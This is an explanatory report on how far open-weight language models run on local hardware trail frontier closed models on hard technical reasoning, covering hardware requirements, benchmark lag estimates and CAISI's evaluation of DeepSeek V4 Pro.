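# Whether locally run open-weight language models can match frontier proprietary models on hard technical reasoning

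## What is being compared

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a document. Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts to improve the predictions. Some developers publish a finished model's parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Others, including the developers of the strongest models, keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. People who want to run a capable model on their own machines therefore need to know how much performance they give up on hard problems in mathematics, science and engineering.

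### Tokens, reasoning traces and experts

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To write, it takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a window of about a million tokens. By the reckoning in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, that is some 1,500 A4 pages. (Artificial Analysis is a firm that tests models and ranks them.)

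Strong models usually write a long reasoning trace before they answer, in which they try an approach, check it, and may abandon it for another. Users can often set how much of this text they want. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the software developer Willison (2026) ran the model at its three effort levels (low, medium and max) and saved the trace in a separate file from the answer.

A benchmark score applies to a model at a particular effort setting, because effort changes results a lot. On the October 2026 version of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at max, for ten times the cost per task. Higher effort uses more tokens. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens on an earlier version of the index, where the median for comparable models was 87 million. Hosted services charge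 for those tokens, while someone running the model on their own hardware has to wait for them. At 77 tokens a second, the speed that Artificial Analysis recorded for the hosted model, generating 150 million tokens in one continuous stream would take more than three weeks.

Open-weight models range in size from under a billion parameters to nearly three trillion, according to Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026). The largest use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing component picks a few of many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, to process each token. Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, 2026, has 256 experts. Its router picks 8 for each token, and one further expert always runs. By the figures in TrustList's *Ergo*, 55 billion of the model's 1.1 trillion parameters, or 5%, are active for each token. K3.1 Pro activates about 104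 billion of its 2.8 trillion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

The design requires much less computation per token, because the arithmetic depends only on the active parameters. It reduces memory requirements far less, because the next token may use any of the experts, so all of them must be stored where the processor can access them quickly.

### Open-weight and closed models

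An open-weight model has trained parameters that others can download and run. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that someone who uses GPT or Claude through an app never has a copy of the model.

An open-source release should include the model's weights and enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer made it. Most open-weight releases do not go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none supplied the account of the training data that the definition requires. Licences also vary. K3.1 Pro and Ergo are each released under their maker's own licence, and Gillin warns that some licences restrict commercial use.

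These distinctions mostly don't affect ability, since a model solves a problem equally well whether or not its training data is public. They matter more for interpreting test scores, because outsiders cannot easily check whether the test questions were in the training data if that data is secret. This applies to most open-weight models as well as closed ones.

A fair measure of how far open models trail has to use the date the weights became available to download, which can be later than the launch date. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own service on October 23, 2026 and published the weights on November 4. For those twelve days, nobody outside the company could run the model themselves. Artificial Analysis tested it during that period and listed it as proprietary on one page and as an open model with "weights not yet released" on another.

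### Why people want a local copy

Local deployment means running a model on hardware that the user owns or controls. One attraction is privacy, because prompts containing unpublished results, medical records or a company's source code need not be sent to an outside provider. Another is control over the model. Amazon (2026) reports that its customers want open weights so that they can run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. A local copy also stays unchanged even if the developer stops offering the model, while users of a closed model depend on a developer who can change, restrict or retire it. A hosted service can also run out of computing capacity. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its capacity.

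Running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, though. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that users may not know what is in a model of uncertain origin, or whether it sends their data back to its developer. The parameters are only numbers and cannot send anything by themselves, so the risk comes from the software used to load and run them. For example, one set of loading instructions on *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, Moonshot AI's download page for the model, turns on a setting that lets code from the model's repository run on the user's machine. Users can read that code first or disconnect the machine from the internet.

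### Workstation, server and cluster

Local hardware varies so much that "can a local model do this?" has no single answer. It helps to separate three levels.

A *workstation* is a single personal computer with one or a few graphics processors (GPUs). Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that one top gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier (the best score reached by any publicly available model) of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The largest models in its comparison had about 33 billion parameters, while K3.1 Pro has roughly 85 times as many.

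A *server* here means a single machine with several accelerators, commonly eight, which are GPUs or similar chips for AI arithmetic. A university department or a medium-sized company can own one. The most compact version of Ergo that Amazon offers is 626 gigabytes, which would in theory fit in the combined memory of eight accelerators with 96 gigabytes each.

A *private cluster* consists of several such servers on a fast network, with the model's parameters spread across them. K3.1 Pro needs a private cluster unless the user compresses it heavily, because it occupies 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

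Using an open-weight model through a hosting company is not local deployment at any level. For example, Amazon both offers Ergo for download and serves it on Bedrock, its cloud platform. A Bedrock customer gets the same model as someone who downloads it, but sends every prompt to Amazon and relies on Amazon to keep the model available. Hosting keeps one advantage of open weights, since a customer unhappy with one host can look for another that runs the same model.

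Many published scores come from hosted copies. Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro in October, before the weights were released, so its scores must describe the model as Moonshot served it. Someone running the full model on a cluster might reproduce those scores, but someone running a compressed copy on a server is less likely to.

### What makes a problem hard

Research-level physics is a clear example of hard technical reasoning. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis scores models on 40 of them, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score on those 40 in October 2026, at 72%. Research mathematics is similar in that the solver has to find an argument that no textbook contains.

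Long engineering tasks are hard in a different way. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, has 132 tasks set in real open-source projects. It grades each attempt on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, and an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 46%. Terminal-Bench-Science tests agents (models that take actions with software tools) on scientific research work in a computer terminal, and a task counts only if the agent's work passes every test.

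Two models that perform similarly on short questions can differ widely on long tasks, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose a job has 50 steps, any mistake makes it fail, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 60% of jobs, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes about 22%. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation understates how many jobs they finish.

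Another category is puzzles unlike any in training, such as an abstract pattern whose rule the solver must work out from a few examples. These puzzles require little specialist knowledge but are hard because the model cannot rely on having seen the same thing before.

Exam questions are a different case, even when they seem hard. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In the scores that Epoch AI collected, Anthropic's Claude 2 got 35% in July 2023, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. OpenAI's o1 reached 75% in December 2024. By July 2025 EXAONE 4.0, an open model with 32 billion parameters that can run on one gaming GPU, scored 74%. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because models had saturated it, meaning that top scores were too close together to distinguish them. The firm's methodology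 page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now classes it as a legacy test, along with the 2025 questions of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

A small open model that matches a closed one on an exam may be much worse on research problems. The choice of tests can change the result even for the best models. In late October, Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding harder tests and more private tests, whose questions or answers are not published. K3.1 Pro's distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed.

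Much of the work people give language models is not hard in this sense. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business-software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models are almost equally accurate on enterprise tasks. DevRev created the benchmark behind that remark and sells software for such tasks, so it is not a neutral judge, but the finding is plausible. For routine work, the choice between open and closed models may come down to price and convenience, while for hard problems it depends on ability.

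### Three comparisons

In December 2026 the leading closed models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models, and Amazon's Ergo is the leading open-weight model from the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for tracking models over time. On December 3, Fable 5.2 scored 368, K3.1 Pro 337 and Ergo 323.

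Those numbers answer only part of the question, which really contains three comparisons:

1. **Closed against open:** the best closed model against the best open-weight model, each on whatever hardware it needs.
2. **Open against runnable:** the best open-weight model against the best one that a given owner can run, which may be a smaller model or a compressed copy of a large one.
3. **Bare against scaffolded:** a model by itself against the same model with a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software that people put around a model without changing its parameters.

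The gap reported in headlines is the one between closed and open models, usually given as a lag in time. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on December 3. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

For owners with modest hardware, the gap between the best open model and the best one they can run adds to the gap between closed and open models, and it can be much larger. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. The best model that would run on one server was ten points behind the leader, and the best for one GPU was 23 points behind. On those figures, hardware limits accounted for 20 of the 23 points lost by the owner of a single GPU. The gap between closed and open models would make up a larger share on the tougher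 October tests.

A scaffold may recover some of this loss. It can let a model run code, look things up, or try a problem many times, and it can use a verifier (a program or second model that judges answers) to pick the best attempt. But users of closed models can build scaffolds too, so a scaffold narrows the gap only if it helps the local model more or if the closed model's user doesn't have one.

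Published scores for a "bare" model sometimes also reflect the software around it. Artificial Analysis runs every model on CritPt v2 in its own agent software, with a Python sandbox. Mozilla notes that the index scored Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, so their scores measure the service as well as the model. A downloaded model comes without these additions, so its owner has to supply them.

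## How many months open models trail closed ones

### Timing a threshold

The lag between closed and open models on a given test score is the time from the day a closed model first reached that score to the day an open-weight model first did. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights on January 20, 2025, and R1 passed several scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. On those scores, open models were 130 days, or 4.3 months, behind.

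Benchmark score thresholds are commonly set five percentage points apart, and different thresholds can give quite different lags. Suppose one release raises the best open score on a test from 22% to 47%, crossing 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 45% on the same day. If closed models crossed 25% ten months earlier and 45% four months earlier, at an even pace in between, the average lag over all five thresholds is seven months. Counting only the highest threshold crossed gives four months. Both numbers are correct, and published estimates use both conventions.

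A lag can also run backward or forward from today. The backward lag is how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open one. The forward lag is how long open models will take to match today's best closed one. People deciding what to run this month mostly need the backward lag, which is also the only one anyone can measure, because open models haven't yet matched today's best closed one.

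Estimates of the forward lag from recent data are too short because they leave out scores that open models have not yet matched. For example, open models have matched some of the scores that closed models first reached three months ago, all in less than three months, but the average omits any scores that will take a year to match. Analysts avoid this bias by assigning each lag to the release date of the open model that ended it, so a long lag is counted in full, though only once it is over.

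*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) traces, release by release, a long stretch in which open models failed to catch up on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-R1 arrived four months after o1-preview but did not match OpenAI's o1 models on these tasks. A new version of R1 in May 2025 came closer. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, all Chinese open models, then roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had caught up. So 4.3 months is a fair figure for the tests on which R1 did catch up, but on WeirdML the lag at that point was more than 11 months.

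### One scale for many tests

Any single benchmark eventually saturates, as GPQA Diamond did, so researchers have to combine many tests to track the frontier over several years.

Item response theory offers a way to do it. The method comes from exam design, and it estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who solved what. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a close relative of it that treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

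score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% as capability rises above the difficulty and zero as it falls below.

Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 150 and its score curve has a slope of 0.1 per point. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, and a model at 158 scores 69%. Models at 170 and 178, also eight points apart, score 88% and 94%. So near the top of a test, a little luck is enough to make an open model appear to match a much better closed one.

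Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that were scored on benchmarks from both sets.

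The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method to current data. Epoch AI sets its scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results to score a model. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points was associated with roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

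Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so old scores change. In its May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60. By September, their scores were 161.71 and 151.00. The gap had grown from under 8 points to almost 11, though neither model had changed.

A more basic weakness is that the formula gives each model a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture what a model can do, and they chose it for simplicity. In their own data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. An open model could therefore be two months behind on the ECI's blend of tests and a year behind on one kind of problem. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to every single-number lag for this reason. He names WeirdML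 and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, as tests on which open models are very far behind, but adds that open models are strong and closer than many people expected.

### Epoch AI's three months and four months

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. Its more precise estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Some of the width of these intervals reflects real changes in the gap over time. In the summer of 2024, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

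Epoch also warned in October that the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was, because several recent open models had too few results to get a score. It guessed that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would outscore DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025, then the leading open model, but in later data gpt-oss-120b has 140.7 and R1 has 142.0. The warning was still sound, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out a month before the estimate, later scored 145.0.

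In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May, with an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The lag was a month longer than in its October estimate, but this is weak evidence that open models were falling back. Four months is well within the October interval, the second estimate covered five months instead of almost three years, and Epoch had changed its procedure. In October it measured the distance between the open and closed frontier curves at each score level. In May it took the best open model available on each day and looked back for the last day on which the closed frontier was not significantly ahead of that model.

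The two May figures, an 8-point gap and a four-month lag, seem inconsistent. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, closed models need 8/14 of a year, or 6.9 months, to gain 8 points, yet Epoch reported a lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch refits the index many times on resampled data. It counts an open model as level with an older closed model if the open one scores higher in at least 5% of those refits, so an open model can count as caught up even if it is probably worse. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

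The remaining month probably reflects how fast the frontier was moving. The best ECI score rose 11.7 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or 16.5 points a year. At that rate, the frontier gains 8 points in 5.8 months. Other start and end dates would give a somewhat different rate, so the close agreement with Epoch's strict figure is partly luck, but a given gap in points does represent less time when the frontier is moving quickly.

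Kimi K3 shows how the 5% rule can shorten a single model's measured lag. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 2026, and it scores 157.33 in Epoch's September data. The first closed model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.55, which OpenAI released on March 5, so the strict lag is 133 days. If the 5% rule treated the two models as level, the lag would run from the release of the next frontier model, GPT-5.5 Pro, on April 23, and would be 84 days. Both counts slightly understate the lag because they stop at K3's launch, and Moonshot had announced the weights only for the end of July, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute.

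GPT-5.4 Pro passed both 157 and 158 points in Epoch's scores on the same day in March. Kimi K3, an open model, reached 157 points 133 days later, but no open model had reached 158 by September 1, 180 days after GPT-5.4 Pro did.

Six months is the more useful of Epoch's two figures for someone deciding whether an open model can replace a closed one, because "not provably worse" is a weak standard for a replacement. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too short because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on the public ones that dominate the index, and closed labs do not always release their best models.

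### From Llama 3.1 to Ergo

The most recent estimate is Raschka's. For each open model, he measures the time between the day its weights became public and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. He scores models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is also an item response theory estimate, built from the firm's own tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*.

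Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, because its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, since a lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The initial lag would have been 52 days if measured from K3.1 Pro's October release on Moonshot's own service. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on December 3, at the level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, so the best American open model trailed the best Chinese one by about three months.

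The table compares Raschka's release-day lags with lags calculated under the strict rule from Epoch's September 2026 scores. Epoch's data predates K3.1 Pro and Ergo.

| Open-weight model | Released | Lag on the Progress Index (days) | Lag on the ECI (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 | 133, to launch |
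| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 | no score |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 | no score |

The large disagreements come mostly from the frontier moving in jumps. Llama 3.1 405B has an ECI score of 128.97, just above the 128.80 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the first closed model to reach its score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days earlier. Had Llama scored two tenths of a point less, the lag would have been measured from GPT-4o and come to 71 days, which is Raschka's figure. DeepSeek-R1 similarly landed between o1-mini and o1, and a score a little over three points lower would have raised its lag from 34 days to 130. On WeirdML, Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to match GPT-4, after more than a year. A lag for one model on one scale can easily be off by two or three months, so averages over many releases are more trustworthy than any single row of the table.

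Mozilla reached a similar number with a different method in September 2026. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. Mozilla fitted trends to the open and closed models in that data and found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so at a given moment the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

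Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours, so that ratio implies an open counterpart would manage about 7 hours. Mozilla concludes that either model will do for tasks under eight hours and that neither will for tasks over twelve. That seems too neat, because both lengths describe tasks that a model completes only half the time, and a user who needs reliable results has to stay well below them. Mozilla also calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, so its agreement with Epoch to within half a month is reassuring but not strong confirmation.

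### Public and private tests

All the estimates so far mix public questions with private ones or rely mainly on public ones. In 2026 the developers of WeirdML applied the threshold method separately to nine public and eight private benchmarks. They collected about 110 pairs of crossings, most at thresholds five percentage points apart. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

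In both groups of benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew. The groups share no benchmarks, so a single unusual benchmark cannot explain the pattern. Counting only Chinese open models gave almost the same result from July 2024 onward.

The longer figure depends on several judgment calls. The method assumes that each benchmark's operators tested every important model, but few have. For each threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 therefore judged whether the model listed as first to cross it really was first, or whether an untested model would have crossed it sooner. The researchers checked these judgments and overruled several, each time to include a data point that Claude had rejected. They also chose the benchmarks. They counted the older thresholds that a new open model clears as well as its top score, which tends to produce longer lags than Raschka's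 method does.

The method is also subject to the winner's curse. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the first model to pass a score threshold is disproportionately likely to have been lucky. Suppose several models have a true ability just under 50% on some test, and each has a 16% chance of scoring above 50%. If the operators test four such closed models, the chance that at least one scores above 50% is about 50%, compared with 16% if they test one such open model. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed models tend to pass the threshold early and the method overestimates the lag.

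Several of the private benchmarks were only partly private. OpenAI had access to problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and testers exposed some ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models when they ran those models through the developers' services. Either could raise closed models' scores. Testers often run Chinese open models on other companies' servers to keep their questions away from the developers, and a faulty setup there can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. The records also vary in quality, and only six of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent group run every model under comparable conditions.

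Nearly all of these errors would lengthen the estimate, so 8 to 10 months is more likely to be too long than too short as a measure of the gap on private tests. But it would take many such errors to bring it down to Epoch's four months. Other estimates from outside the usual public tests also tend to be longer than four months. The US government estimates eight months, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven for cybersecurity, and AISI found four to seven for cybersecurity.

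The WeirdML developers speculate that the gap is even larger on everyday work. They reason that AI labs train models on the kinds of task that make good benchmarks, where a program can check the answers, and that the big closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

### The forecast for December 3, 2026

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page from June 2026, plots for each record-setting open model how many months earlier a closed model had reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to a similar chart, starting from the summer of 2024, and found that the line reached zero around December 3, 2026.

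Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not believe the line himself. He repeated the exercise on 18 separate measurements from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other tests it grew moderately. He concluded that one could predict parity by Christmas or a permanent five-month lag, depending on the measure.

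The projection seemed accurate for a few weeks. On July 17, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. But on the projected date, Raschka published a comparison that put the best open model 93 days behind. Ergo, released two days earlier, was almost six months behind.

The forecast concerned the Intelligence Index, while Raschka used the Progress Index, but it fails on both. Kimi K3.1 Pro also trailed the leader on the Intelligence Index, even on the easier tests that the index used until late October.

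The June charts also relied heavily on one scoring method. The smallest lag in them was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the same Intelligence Index score as Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the ECI, V4 Pro scores 149.24. The first closed model to score higher was GPT-5, which OpenAI released 260 days before V4 Pro, a lag of eight and a half months. One possible reason for the difference is that the Intelligence Index averages raw test scores without the S-curve, so gaps shrink as models approach the top of a test, and an open model can tie with a much stronger closed one. Coding tests with public questions may also have contributed.

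A straight line is a poor model of the lag because it doesn't stop at zero. Dborin's line would have put open models ahead from early 2027, by a growing margin. However fast open models catch up, the lag can reach zero only if a developer releases the weights of the world's best publicly available model on the day it comes out.

By Mozilla's fit, the task length that open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Open models were 0.8 of a doubling behind in September 2026, so they would catch up about 10.7 months later, in the summer of 2027. That holds only if both rates last until then, and Mozilla describes its fit as simplified.

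## Results on hard problems the models have not seen

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026. In DeepSeek's technical report, it scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models then about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, ran nine benchmarks that month and concluded that V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, a closed model about eight months old. The nine included two sets of problems that V4 Pro was very unlikely to have seen in training, and it scored poorly on both.

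CAISI (2026) downloaded the model's weights and ran it on cloud servers with Nvidia H200 and B200 accelerators, so its scores are roughly what the owner of a private cluster could expect. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including maximum reasoning effort. To check the setup for mistakes, it also reran GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score.

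For tasks that take many steps, CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent, a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. CAISI limited each attempt to one million weighted tokens for the hardest coding and security tasks and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 30 school competition maths problems | 97% | 92% | 100% |
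| PUMaC 2024 | 55 school competition maths problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | 58 school competition maths problems | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond | multiple-choice graduate science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | science olympiad problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 489 fixes to popular open-source projects | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | rewriting a software tool in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
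| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 computer security puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |

On the three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 and came within three points of GPT-5.5. It trailed GPT-5.5 by about one problem in 30 on OTIS-AIME, and both models missed about two problems in 55 on PUMaC. Strong models now score near the maximum on these tests, so a tie is weak evidence that the models would match on harder mathematics.

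CAISI describes two tests, PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set, as held out and uncontaminated, meaning that the questions are unlikely to be in any model's training data. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 34 points on PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and has not published, and by 33 on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.5 led by only 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test whose questions are public.

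The table doesn't quite show that V4 Pro did well only on questions it had already seen. Its largest deficit, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. On FrontierScience, which is also public, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 even though no model came close to a perfect score. The results fit about as well with the explanation that V4 Pro was close behind on questions with a short, checkable answer and far behind on long or unfamiliar tasks. In this set, the public tests are mostly the ones with short answers, with SWE-Bench Verified the main exception, and nine tests are too few to separate the two explanations.

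### What a 460-point gap means

CAISI also combined the results into one ability score per model, with a version of item response theory simpler than the one behind Epoch AI's index. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each individual task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. There is no slope to fit, and the method scores every question separately instead of treating a benchmark as one big question.

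CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14, which is a success rate of 14/15, or 93%. The margins of error on the two scores put that rate between 92% and 95%. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

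Fourteen times the odds on each task is consistent with the smaller differences in the table, because averaging easy tasks with hard ones hides much of the gap. On PortBench, 44% against 78% is an odds ratio of only about 4.5. Suppose V4 Pro has a 5% chance on a third of a test's tasks, 50% on another third and 95% on the rest, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would get about 43%, 93% and 99.6%, for an average of 79%. These averages are very close to the results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The practical difference shows up mostly on tasks near the limit of the weaker model's ability, where a user is most likely to notice it.

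Opus 4.6 scored 999, about 200 points above V4 Pro, so it would succeed about 76% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The closed model with the score nearest to V4 Pro's in CAISI's table was GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that scored 749.

If V4 Pro really was level with GPT-5, closed models gained about 460 points on this scale in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, the odds of solving a given task doubled about every ten weeks.

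### Objections to the eight-month figure

Nobody outside CAISI can run PortBench, so outsiders can't look for flawed tasks or check whether the tasks happen to suit American models. Keeping the tasks private helps keep them out of training data, and CAISI said in May that it would publish a fuller description. But the result doesn't depend on PortBench. V4 Pro's deficit is almost the same on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles written by the ARC Prize Foundation, which has no connection to DeepSeek's rivals or to the US government's tests. The deficit is larger on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which anyone can run. The semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are less secure, since closed models may have been exposed to some of them in earlier testing.

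CAISI says it committed to its suite before seeing any results, and it published the six tests on which V4 Pro did well alongside the three on which it did badly. This makes it less likely that CAISI picked tests to make a Chinese model look bad. The weighting of the tests matters more than their selection. CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight, so a domain with one test counts as much as one with three. Applied to the nine tests in the table, that rule would give half the total weight to PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the three on which V4 Pro was furthest behind. A user who only wanted answers to science and mathematics questions would weight the tests differently and get a shorter lag.

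CAISI's test settings are harder to defend completely. Reproducing DeepSeek's score on a multiple-choice exam shows that the model was loaded properly, but an agent session of several hundred thousand tokens can go wrong in ways the exam would not reveal. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent and token budgets. Every model faced the same restrictions, but these may have lowered some models' scores more than others'. V4 Pro is also cheap enough to run that a user could afford to give it more than a million tokens. Only CAISI could test this on PortBench, and it has not published a result.

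Results from other tests are the best reply. On Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro also scores just below GPT-5, which is eight and a half months older. The UK's AISI found V4 Pro comparable on short cybersecurity tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. On a long task, AISI found it weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old. The only independent figure close to DeepSeek's two months came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of that time, which had easier tests. V4 Pro's lag seems to be five to nine months, with the longer end applying to long or unfamiliar tasks.

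### Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

CAISI, which has tested several Chinese open models since 2025, had already found near-parity on competition mathematics in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, against 91.8% for GPT-5, the best American model in the comparison. But on Cybench, a set of security tasks for agents, it scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5%, and on SWE-Bench Verified it was about seven points behind. Open models' scores on OTIS-AIME rose quickly, from 58% for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, to 84% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 97% for V4 Pro.

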